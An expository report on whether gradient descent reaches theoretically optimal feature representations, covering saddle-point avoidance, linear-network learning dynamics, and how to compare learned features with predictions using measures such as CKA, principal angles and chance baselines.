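# Whether Gradient Descent Finds Structured Optimal Representations, and How to Test Learned Features Against Theory

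## What it means for training to find an optimal representation

A neural network converts each input, such as an image or a word, into vectors of numbers before producing its output. Researchers call these vectors the network's features, or its representation of the input. In a classifier, "features" usually means the vector just before the last layer, which *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) treats as the input to an ordinary linear classifier. The network learns its features through training, which starts from random weights and changes them step by step to improve a numerical objective. For some objectives, mathematicians can derive a formula for the best possible features without training a network, and researchers can then check whether training finds them.

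Suppose each input has two coordinates that vary independently around zero, the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1, and a network may keep only one number per input. Put the variances into the matrix M = diag(4, 1). Give the network two weights, x = (x₁, x₂), so that its feature for an input z is x₁z₁ + x₂z₂. One way to choose the weights is to minimise

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, use this objective as their warm-up example. The solution is the one familiar from principal component analysis: the weights should point along the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which the data vary most, with length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. Here that gives (2, 0) or (−2, 0). The network should keep the first coordinate and drop the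 second.

### The example in numbers

Gradient descent repeats the update x ← x − α∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient and α the step size. As α shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dx/dt = −∇f(x). This is gradient flow, and theorists often analyse it in place of gradient descent because it is easier to solve. In the example it reads

dx₁/dt = x₁(4 − x₁² − x₂²), dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₁² − x₂²).

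Both right-hand sides are zero at five points: (±2, 0), (0, ±1) and the origin. The objective equals ¼ at (±2, 0) and is no lower anywhere else, so these two points are global minimisers. A local minimiser meets a weaker condition, that no nearby point has a lower value.

At (0, 1) the gradient is zero, although the objective equals 4, sixteen times the minimum. The curvature distinguishes this point from a minimum. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is diag(−3, 2) there, so a small change in x₂ in either direction raises the objective, while a small change in x₁ lowers it. A point with zero gradient and at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue is a strict saddle. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, include local maximisers with a negative eigenvalue in this definition, so the origin is also a strict saddle under their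 convention.

Training finds one of the two optima, (±2, 0), from any start where x₁ is not zero. The two equations imply that the ratio x₁/x₂ grows as e^(3t), so the weights turn towards the first axis however small x₁ is at the start. From (0.01, 1) with a step size of 0.1, x₁ grows by about 30% a step and becomes comparable to 1 after about twenty steps. If x₁ starts at exactly zero, it stays zero and the weights never leave the second axis. These starts form a line in the plane, and a random draw from a continuous distribution lands on a given line with probability zero.

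### Three separate questions

Even in two dimensions, there are three separate claims to establish. The first describes the optimum, which can be derived by algebra without considering gradient descent. The second is that training from random weights reaches that optimum, which is a claim about dynamics and needs its own proof. The third is that a real network's features match the formula, which has to be measured. The features can fail to match even if both theorems hold, because the real network has nonlinear layers, limited data and a practical optimiser, which the theorems leave out. They can also match where nobody has proved convergence.

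A proof of the optimum's form does not show that training finds it. A plot of a trained network that resembles the optimum is evidence about that one network, and there may still be no proof that training gets there from random weights. When the proof and the plot appear side by side, readers can easily mistake them for a proof that it does. Measuring the resemblance is also difficult because two networks can hold the same features up to a rotation and disagree in every coordinate, so researchers need a measure of agreement that ignores such differences.

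### Why random starts miss strict saddles

The standard tool for the question about dynamics is a theorem from *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016). It assumes that f has continuous second derivatives and a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some constant L. It also assumes a constant step size smaller than 1/L and a starting point drawn from a distribution with a density. Under these conditions, gradient descent has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. If, in addition, every saddle is strict and isolated and the iterates converge, they converge to a local minimiser with probability one.

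The proof generalises what happened on the line x₁ = 0. Close to a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, this factor is larger than 1, so the iterates move away unless they lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has zero volume. Iterates that start farther away can also land on this surface. But when α is below 1/L, the update is invertible and smooth in both directions, so the set of starting points that land on the surface after k steps also has zero volume, as does the union of these sets over all k.

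Mathematicians have since relaxed most of the conditions. The 2017 paper by Lee and colleagues drops the requirement that saddles be isolated. This matters for networks because one can often change two neighbouring weight matrices in ways that cancel, so saddles come in continuous families. The Lipschitz condition fails even in the opening example, because a fourth-degree polynomial has unbounded curvature. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Muşat and Boumal, 2025) removes the Lipschitz condition and shows that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) extends the result to step sizes that shrink to zero on a schedule fixed in advance.

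### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees a local minimiser, which may be a poor one. To conclude that training finds the global optimum, we also need to prove that the landscape is benign, meaning that every critical point is either a strict saddle or a global minimiser. Chi and colleagues prove this for the opening example when the largest eigenvalue of M is strictly larger than the others. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) takes the same approach to linear networks, combining saddle avoidance with a classification of the critical points.

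It also sets no time limit. Gradient descent can escape a single saddle quickly. In an example from *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017), f = x₁² − x₂² and the step size is ¼, so x₁ halves at every step and x₂ grows by half. If x₂ starts at 10⁻⁶, it reaches 1 in 35 steps, and if it starts at 10⁻¹², it needs only 69. A succession of saddles can take much longer. If the coordinate needed to leave the second saddle halves during every step spent at the first, it needs about 1.7 times as many steps to grow back. The time grows by the same factor at each later saddle, so the twentieth takes over 25,000 times as long as the first.

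Du and colleagues built a smooth function of d variables on which this happens from ordinary random starts, uniform or Gaussian, so gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in d. A variant that adds a small random kick when the gradient becomes small takes polynomial time. It is less clear that the noise in ordinary training, which comes from computing gradients on small samples of the data, has the same effect. Lee and colleagues point out that this noise often lacks variance in some directions.

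*A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example of a similar slowdown with two variables. In simulations with nine saddles, plain gradient descent eventually got stuck permanently because rounding placed a coordinate exactly on the line that leads into a saddle, an event with probability zero in exact arithmetic. Because these functions were specially constructed, they do not show that typical network objectives behave this badly, only that a guarantee of almost surely avoiding saddles does not guarantee training in a reasonable time.

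The theorem does not cover non-strict saddles, which have no negative curvature and where the function decreases only through third-order or higher terms. The simplest example is f(x) = x³ at zero. Musat and Boumal note that gradient descent with a modest step size converges to zero from an interval of positive starting points, even though the function is lower just to the left of zero.

Neural networks can also have non-strict saddles, which are saddle points with no direction of negative curvature. Take a three-layer linear network with one weight per layer and the loss (w₃w₂w₁ − 1)². Near zero weights, the lowest-order term that varies is −2w₁w₂w₃, which is cubic, so every second derivative is zero when all the weights are zero. With two layers, the term would be −2w₁w₂, which has a direction of negative curvature. In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres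 and Gerchinovitz (2021) show that, for squared loss under mild assumptions on the data, linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles. Deeper ones also have non-strict saddles, including the point where all weights are zero. They trained five-layer linear networks starting near each kind of saddle. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, left the strict saddles quickly but often spent many epochs on a plateau near the non-strict ones. Someone watching only the loss could mistake such a plateau for the end of training.

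### Free features and network weights

Many exact results about features leave out almost all of the network's weights. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, treat the feature vector of every training example as a free variable and optimise these vectors together with the last layer. This assumption of unconstrained features is justified by the ability of large networks to fit almost anything on their training set. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that the features exist only for the training examples, so the model cannot generalise to new inputs.

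A real network may be unable to produce the free optimum. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) shows that a two-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can reach it only if some first-layer weights map the data to the optimal features. Suppose the inputs 1 and 3 belong to the same class, and the optimum gives them the same nonzero feature vector. A ReLU layer without bias terms maps 1 to some vector v and 3 to 3v, which are equal only if v is zero.

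Training can also fail to find an optimum that the network is able to produce. Suppose the objective is (h − 1)² for a single feature h. If h is optimized directly, gradient flow takes it to 1 from any starting value. Now suppose the network computes h = w³ from one weight w. It can still produce the optimum, with w = 1, but the derivative with respect to w is 6w²(w³ − 1), which is also zero at w = 0. Gradient flow from any negative w converges to 0, which gives h = 0. The objective's only stationary point in h is its minimum, so the one at w = 0 comes from how the network computes h.

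The appeal to large networks therefore addresses whether suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this appeal in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, where they prove a benign landscape for an objective that gives each class its own subspace. Their proof treats the features as free variables, and they describe the same problem over network weights as extraordinarily difficult to analyse.

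### Small starting weights and the choice among optima

An objective often has many global minimisers, in which case a formula for the optimum does not determine which one training will reach. A two-layer linear network with one weight per layer and the loss ½(uv − 1)² has infinitely many, since every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant on this loss. From the start (0.03, 0.01) it ends within 0.001 of (1, 1). From (3, 0.1) it ends near (3.02, 0.33), which has the same loss but a hidden feature three times as large. If both weights start near zero, u² − v² stays near zero, so training ends near one of the two balanced solutions, (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

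In larger models, small starting weights also favor some solutions over others because parts of the weights grow at different rates. Mixon and colleagues ran gradient descent on free features with three classes and three examples per class. As they shrank the starting values, the end point approached one highly symmetric solution among the many with zero loss. They explain this with an approximation valid near zero, in which the part of the weights that lines up each example's features with the last layer's weights for its class grows like e^(√N·t), with N examples per class, while the rest stays bounded. A smaller start gives the aligned part more time to grow before the approximation breaks down, so it dominates by then. They also proved that a start exactly inside the aligned subspace reaches the symmetric solution, provided the starting weights have high enough rank. For starts that are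 small but outside that subspace, only a simulation supports the claim that the path stays close to it throughout. In deeper networks, small starting weights also have the drawback of placing the start next to the non-strict saddle at zero.

Larger scales can lead to a different regime, which researchers describe with the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output f(x; θ) and weights θ, the kernel is

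K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x; θ) · ∇_θ f(x′; θ),

the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs. It measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the output at x. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that some networks fit their data while their weights barely move. The kernel then stays close to its starting value, the network behaves as a linear model in its weights, and for squared loss with small steps an explicit formula, kernel regression, gives the final predictions. The field calls this lazy training, and calls training that changes the features rich.

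Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and clustered around the three target directions. When the output was multiplied by 30, the loss also fell, but the hidden weights hardly moved. The hidden features of a lazy network, like the one in the second case, stay close to their random starting values, so a formula for optimal hidden features will generally not describe them, even if the network predicts well.

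## How learned features are compared with a predicted solution

To test a formula for optimal features, a researcher derives the prediction, decides which differences from it to ignore, chooses a measure of agreement, calculates the score expected by chance, and then scores the trained network. The middle steps involve choices, and anyone who makes them after seeing the features can make a poor match look good.

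Running N inputs through a network with p features gives a matrix X with N rows and p columns, where each column lists one feature's values. The formula for the predicted solution gives a matrix Y for the same inputs. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before comparing X and Y, so that a constant offset does not count as agreement.

### Differences that do not count

In the two-weight example that opened this report, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) were equally good, so a fair test ignores the sign. With several features, more solutions can be equally good. *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) derives the features that a simplified network learns when it is trained to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image. The formula includes a rotation that depends only on the random starting weights, so a fair test ignores rotations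 too.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, arranges the transformations a measure can ignore in a hierarchy. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotating the features, and a rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others. One argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next linear layer could undo any of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring only rotations and uniform scaling. One reason, restated in *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021), is that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for any network with at least as many features as inputs. With N inputs, linear combinations of N independent features can produce any list of N values, so the measure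 cannot distinguish between such networks.

When learned features are compared with a theory, the theory's prediction determines which differences the measure should ignore. If the formula fixes the features up to a rotation, the measure should ignore rotations. If it assigns one wave frequency to each neuron, the measure should ignore only the order of the neurons, because a rotation would mix the frequencies and erase the predicted pattern.

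### Six measures on one example

Suppose a formula predicts ten features, each a vector of values on 2,000 inputs. The ten vectors are orthogonal. The first has squared norm 10, and the other nine each have squared norm 1. A trained network learns the first feature exactly. Its other nine features have the right norms but are orthogonal to all ten predicted features. This network's scores on six common measures differ widely.

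The eigenvalue spectrum lists the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, XᵀX/N, which are the variances along the principal components. Principal angles instead compare the directions of two subspaces. If the columns of V and V̂ form orthonormal bases of two d-dimensional subspaces, the cosines of the d principal angles are the singular values of V̂ᵀV (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014, *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*). Subspace alignment is the average of the squared cosines.

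Procrustes fitting looks for the rotation Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X. If YᵀX has the singular value decomposition AΣBᵀ, the best choice is Q = ABᵀ, and the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖ gives a score between 0 and 1. Centred kernel alignment, usually shortened to CKA, is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² again adds up squared entries. It measures whether the two sets of features agree on which inputs are similar. A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to predict some target from the features and then scores on inputs held back from its training. Here the targets are the ten predicted features.

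| Measure | Result in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue spectrum | Perfect match | Which directions carry the variance |
| Principal angles | One of 0°, nine of 90° | How much variance each direction carries |
| Subspace alignment | 0.10 | Variance, and whether a middling score comes from a few exact matches or many loose ones |
| Procrustes fit | 0.53 | Whether the error lies in lengths or in directions |
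| CKA | 0.92 | Errors in directions with little variance |
| Linear probe | Complete success on the first feature, failure on the other nine | Whether the target is prominent in the features or barely present |

CKA is high because the shared direction contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator, while the denominator is only 100 + 9 = 109. If every feature had the same length, CKA would equal the subspace alignment. Both numbers are correct, but they test different predictions. A theory of which functions the network computes is wrong about nine of the ten, even though a theory of which inputs the network represents similarly is mostly right.

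Some of the measures bound each other. For orthonormal bases, the squared Procrustes error equals the sum of 2(1 − cos θ) over the principal angles θ, and is at most twice the sum of sin²θ. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) uses this inequality to turn a bound on the angles into a bound on the distance after the best rotation.

### The score expected by chance

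For subspace alignment, the chance value takes only a few lines. Let the rows of P be an orthonormal basis of one d-dimensional subspace of an N-dimensional space, and the rows of P′ a basis of another. Then

a(P, P′) = (1/d)·‖PP′ᵀ‖².

If the subspaces are identical, PP′ᵀ is a d × d rotation matrix. Its squared entries add up to d, so a = 1 for any choice of bases. If P′ is random, each of its rows is a unit vector whose squared length is, on average, spread evenly over all N directions. An average share of d/N then falls inside the first subspace, so the expected value of a is also d/N.

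Simon and colleagues compare 50-dimensional subspaces on 2,000 images, counting both copies of each, so the alignment expected by chance is 50/2,000 = 0.025. (Their prose gives the maximum as d and the chance value as d²/N, before division by d, while their table lists the divided value.) The alignment between random subspaces of this size has a standard deviation of only about 0.0007, so even a score of 0.03 would be unlikely to arise by chance. For two-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space, the alignment expected by chance is 0.5. When d equals N, the chance value is 1 and the measure is useless, as is any other measure that ignores all invertible linear maps.

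Papers also define alignment differently. *High-Dimensional SGD Aligns with Emerging Outlier Eigenspaces* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network's weights line up with certain eigenvectors. It measures alignment as the length of a vector's projection onto a subspace divided by the vector's own length, without squaring the ratio. In one of the paper's simulations, the subspace has 10 dimensions out of 1,000, so a random vector would score about 0.1 on this scale and 0.01 on the squared one.

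The other measures also need baselines, which can be high. Two unrelated sets of 10,000 random features on 100 inputs score about 0.99 or more under both Procrustes fitting and CKA, because with so many random features, any two inputs are nearly orthogonal in both sets. The simplest remedy is to use many more inputs than features. Otherwise, researchers should report the score that random features of the same shape would get.

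### When single eigenvectors cannot be tested

Many formulas for optimal features name the eigenvectors of some matrix Σ. The matrix that a researcher measures, Σ̂, differs from it because data are finite and training is imperfect. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can move as a result. In the version that Yu and colleagues prove, the angle θ between the two jth eigenvectors satisfies

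sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ₒₚ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁),

where λⱼ is the jth eigenvalue of Σ and ‖·‖ₒₚ is the largest eigenvalue of the error in absolute value. The smaller the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalues, the weaker the guarantee.

Let Σ = diag(3.01, 3, 1) and let the error have size 0.05. The gap for the first eigenvector is 0.01, and the bound on the sine of its rotation angle is 10, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. An error of 0.05 in the two entries that link the first two coordinates turns the leading eigenvector by 42°, and an error of −0.05 in those entries turns it by 42° the other way. Two networks could therefore both be within 0.05 of the theory and have leading eigenvectors 84° apart.

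The plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors is much more stable. For a subspace of dimension d, Yu and colleagues bound the square root of the summed squared sines of the principal angles by 2√d·‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ₒₚ divided by the gap between the subspace's eigenvalues and the rest. Here the gap is 2, so an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.071. The sum of squared sines equals d(1 − a), where a is the subspace alignment, so any network within 0.05 of the theory has an alignment of at least 0.997 with the predicted plane. A lower alignment is evidence against either the theory or the assumption that the error is at most 0.05.

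When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so there is no single one to test. Sine and cosine waves of the same frequency often have equal eigenvalues. If a researcher keeps the top d eigenvectors, and the last eigenvalue kept nearly equals the first one dropped, the subspace is as unstable as a single eigenvector with a nearly tied eigenvalue. The original theorem involves gaps between theoretical and measured eigenvalues, but Yu and colleagues need only the theoretical ones, so a researcher can work out which subspaces are testable before training. Their condition is close to the best possible. In one of their examples the gap is 2, and an error barely larger than 1 makes the top subspace orthogonal to the predicted one.

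### How finite samples distort a flat spectrum

A sloping eigenvalue spectrum is not evidence of structure until a researcher has compared it with the spread that sampling noise alone produces. Suppose a network's p features are independent and each has variance 1. Their true covariance matrix is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1, but the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from N samples are spread out. When p and N are large and r = p/N is at most 1, they fill the interval from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)² (the Marchenko–Pastur law). With two samples per feature, r = 0.5 and the estimated eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91. The largest is about 34 times the smallest, even though the true variance is the same in every direction. With a hundred samples per feature, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21.

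In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) apply the law to random weight matrices, where the noise variance σ² multiplies both edges of the band. They describe learning as the moment an isolated eigenvalue leaves the band and its eigenvector begins to overlap with the signal. In their linear model, the eigenvalue for a single signal direction of strength θ² leaves the band when θ² exceeds σ²(√r + r), or about 1.21σ² at r = 0.5. Weaker signals stay hidden inside the band, so an eigenvalue there does not prove that the network has learned nothing. In *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, Ettori (2026) uses the same band as a noise baseline for the hidden activations of language models and treats the eigenvalues outside it as the informative ones.

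The law assumes independent samples, but crops of the same photograph or words from the same document are not independent. The effective number of samples is therefore smaller than N, and noise alone spreads the eigenvalues over a wider band than the law predicts. A researcher can estimate this band by shuffling each feature separately across photographs or documents, keeping its values from the same photograph or document together.

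### Waves that smooth data produce

Some theories predict that a network's features are sine and cosine waves. But principal component analysis can produce waves even from data that contain none, an effect Maxwell Shinn (2023) called phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording's commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), names two common causes: signals that vary smoothly over time or space, and slightly shifted copies of one signal.

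The first cause follows from the structure of the covariance matrix. Suppose the measurements sit at equally spaced points on a circle, and the covariance between two points depends only on their distance. Each row of the matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. If nearby points are more alike than distant ones, low-frequency waves get the largest eigenvalues. This produces the signature that *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes, in which each component has a different frequency and the lower frequencies have more variance.

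Even a random walk has this signature. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the kth principal component follows the curve cos(πkt/n) over the n steps and explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, even though every step of the walk is random. When they tracked the weights of a large image classifier during training, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. A forum post, *the purposeful drunkard*, warns that plots of a transformer's activations from layer to layer can show the same pattern, because each layer adds its output to a running total.

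For shifted copies, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation. Let every neuron respond with the same bump z(t), scaled by aᵢ and shifted by a small time τᵢ. Then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

so a second component appears in the shape of the bump's slope, and higher-order terms add further ones. A single signal now looks like several oscillating ones.

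Very different datasets can share wave-shaped components, as Dyer and Kording stress, so finding waves is weak evidence of where they came from. Components that differ from what smoothness alone would produce are more informative, and a theory is easier to test if it predicts particular frequencies rather than just waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* examines a network trained on the properties of atomic nuclei. The first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. This pattern flips at every step, which makes it the fastest possible wave on the whole numbers, so smoothness alone would rank it last.

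### Matches that are partly built in

Some of the agreement between learned features and a predicted solution comes from the fitting procedure. A rotation in 50 dimensions has 1,225 adjustable angles, and a researcher may also choose the number of dimensions, the layer and the training step. Fitting all of these on half the inputs and scoring on the other half can detect a rotation that has only fit noise. It does not correct for trying many layers and reporting the best, because the same layer may match well on both halves for reasons unrelated to the theory.

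The prediction may also contain information from the network under test. In their comparison with image networks, Simon and colleagues computed the predicted features from the neural tangent kernel after training. Some agreement is expected because, when the last layer is linear, this kernel includes the inner products of the last hidden layer's features, and the network computes its outputs from those same features. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training generally agreed less well, though still better than chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that a trained network's gradients and outputs are related, but much weaker evidence that the theory can predict the outputs from the data and the starting weights.

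Linear probes have a similar weakness because the researcher supplies the target. For example, twenty random ReLU units with biases will typically map the four combinations of two bits to four linearly independent vectors. A probe can then read off any function of the two bits, including whether they differ, from an untrained network. With larger datasets, held-out inputs show whether the probe has memorised its examples, but random features can still carry enough information for a probe to succeed on new inputs. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available to a linear readout, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

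### Controls

Repeating the comparison on an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the inputs. This baseline is usually harder to beat than random subspaces, because even random weights turn similar images into similar features. For probes, the gap in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks is more informative than the trained network's accuracy alone.

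Shuffling breaks a relationship that the theory depends on and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. If features are predicted to reflect the class labels, training the network on shuffled labels should remove the match between the learned features and the predicted solution. If they are predicted to reflect which images form a pair, re-pairing the images at random should remove it. A match that remains has some other source, such as the smoothness of the inputs.

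An alignment score is also hard to interpret without the score of a competing formula on the same test. Simon and colleagues tried a formula that uses only the leading eigenvectors of the trained network's kernel and leaves out which images form a pair. It reached alignments of 0.45 to 0.51, against 0.52 to 0.62 for the full theory. Both ranges are far above 0.025, so only the difference between them, about 0.1 or less, is evidence for the part of the theory that concerns pairs. When two explanations predict the same spectrum, as happens with networks that learn modular addition, measuring that spectrum cannot distinguish them.

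Changing the data tests whether the learned features change as the theory predicts. In the opening example, the two coordinates had variances 4 and 1, and the optimum kept the first. Multiplying the second coordinate by three raises its variance to 9, so a newly trained network should drop the first coordinate and end at (0, 3) or (0, −3). An explanation based on the architecture or on a tendency of the optimiser gives no reason to expect the switch or the new length.

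The measure itself also needs to be checked. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* describes a test for this. A researcher trains two copies of a network from different random weights and checks whether the measure pairs each layer with its counterpart in the other copy. The same runs show how much the learned features vary with the initial weights. If two networks have an alignment of only 0.7 with each other, no single predicted subspace can match both perfectly.

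These controls are more convincing if the researcher specifies in advance the prediction's formula, the layer, the number of dimensions, the measure, and the score that would count as failure. For the intervention above, the researcher would write down (0, ±3) and a tolerance before training the second network.

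## Linear networks, where training can be solved exactly

A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear units in between. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so adding layers doesn't expand what the network can compute. Adding layers does change how the network learns, and it creates hidden features, which can vary widely without changing the output. The equations that describe training are simple enough that, under some assumptions, researchers can derive formulas for these features at every moment of training.

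### The linear autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. In the linear case, an encoder B turns n inputs into p features, a decoder A turns them back, and training minimises the sum of ‖x − ABx‖² over the data. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out the whole landscape for a covariance matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues. Put any p of its eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix U. Then for every invertible matrix C,

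A = UC, B = C⁻¹Uᵀ

is a critical point. The product AB projects the data onto the chosen eigenvectors, and the remaining error is the variance in the directions left out. Only the top p eigenvectors give a minimum. All other critical points, including those where A or B has lower rank, are saddles.

Suppose three coordinates have variances 9, 4 and 1, and the network has two features. Keeping the first two coordinates leaves an error of 1, keeping the first and third leaves 4, and keeping the last two leaves 9. The second choice is a saddle because tilting the plane of kept coordinates from the third axis towards the second steadily lowers the error. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, count the independent rotations that lower the error at each such saddle. In this example, there is one at error 4 and there are two at error 9. This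 fits Baldi's warning that saddles with lower error have fewer directions of escape and are harder to leave.

Baldi and Hornik thought it unlikely that gradient descent would stop at a saddle, but could not rule it out. The saddle-avoidance theorems in the first section of this report have since settled that question for linear networks. Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that every local minimum is still global in deeper linear networks.

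Because C is arbitrary, the theory fixes only the subspace that the features span, so no hidden unit needs to match an eigenvector. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at a C that looks random, and thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to principal component analysis.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes much of this freedom. Kunin and colleagues add λ(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss and show that the encoder then equals the transposed decoder at every critical point, which leaves only rotations of the features undetermined. At the minimum, the decoder scales each direction it keeps by √(1 − λ/σ²), where σ² is the corresponding eigenvalue of the data matrix XXᵀ. With λ = 1 and eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, the factors are 0.94, 0.87 and 0. Because the two nonzero factors differ, a singular value decomposition of the decoder recovers the individual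 directions. Kunin and colleagues began this work in response to a published theorem that ordinary linear autoencoders reveal these directions. They read the accompanying code, found that it used weight decay, and wrote to the theorem's author, who retracted the theorem.

A linear network can reach its optimum without learning useful features. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes data with a hidden direction that cannot be detected from the covariance matrix. A linear autoencoder's weights overlap with that direction no more than random weights would, while a nonlinear autoencoder can find it.

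### Learning one mode at a time

The landscape says where training ends. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved for the path as well. Their network computes W₂W₁x and learns to predict a target y under squared error. Gradient flow gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_xx), τ dW₂/dt = (Σ_yx − W₂W₁Σ_xx)W₁ᵀ,

where Σ_xx adds up xxᵀ over the examples, Σ_yx adds up yxᵀ, and τ is one over the learning rate. Assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning that Σ_xx is the identity. The singular value decomposition then splits the task into modes:

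Σ_yx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links an input pattern v to an output pattern u with strength s. Let aₖ = W₁vₖ be the hidden vector that the kth input pattern produces, and let bₖ = W₂ᵀuₖ be the hidden direction from which the network reads the kth output pattern. In these variables,

τ daₖ/dt = (sₖ − aₖ·bₖ)bₖ − Σ_{j≠k}(aₖ·bⱼ)bⱼ,

and bₖ obeys the same equation with a and b exchanged. The first term pulls aₖ and bₖ together until their inner product equals sₖ. The sum makes different modes compete for hidden directions. If each mode starts with aₖ and bₖ along a hidden direction of its own, orthogonal to all the others, the sum is zero and stays zero.

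Only the lengths a and b then change, and a² − b² stays constant. If the two lengths start equal, the learned strength u = ab obeys τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), which has the solution

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

Each mode's strength follows a sigmoid, growing exponentially at a rate proportional to s and then leveling off at s. It reaches half its final value at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1), so the network learns strong modes first.

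This example is adapted from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. A network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Each input is a vector with a single 1 that marks the item, so Σ_xx is the identity. Every mode starts at strength 10⁻⁶.

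| Mode | Singular value | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four items | 2.65 | 2.8τ | 0.7τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.1τ | 0.7τ |
| Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 0.7τ |

At 4.8τ, the network has learned 90% of the distinction between animals and plants but only 1.4% of the distinction between canary and salmon. Larger starting values make the steps less distinct. Starting from 10⁻³, the network would have learned 21% of the canary-salmon distinction by the time it had learned 90% of the animal-plant distinction. A network with a single weight matrix does not learn in steps, because every mode approaches its final value at the same exponential rate. Similar stepwise learning occurs in contrastive image models, and word embeddings lead to a related matrix factorisation, as later sections discuss.

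The same solution also gives the hidden features. Up to a rotation, an item's coordinate along a mode is √u times its entry in v. The network separates animals from plants before it separates individual species. At 4.8τ, the canary and the salmon are 0.17 apart in the hidden layer, and each is 1.25 from either plant. By the end of training, the two animals are 1.41 apart, and each is 1.65 from either plant.

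The solution also predicts a temporary mistake. The first two modes both make the salmon resemble the canary, so the network's output for "the salmon can fly" rises to about 0.47 by 4.8τ. It returns to the correct value of 0 only as the third mode grows. In a one-layer network that starts at zero, the contributions to this output cancel throughout training, so it stays at 0. A researcher can therefore test the theory on how individual predictions change during training, as well as on the final features.

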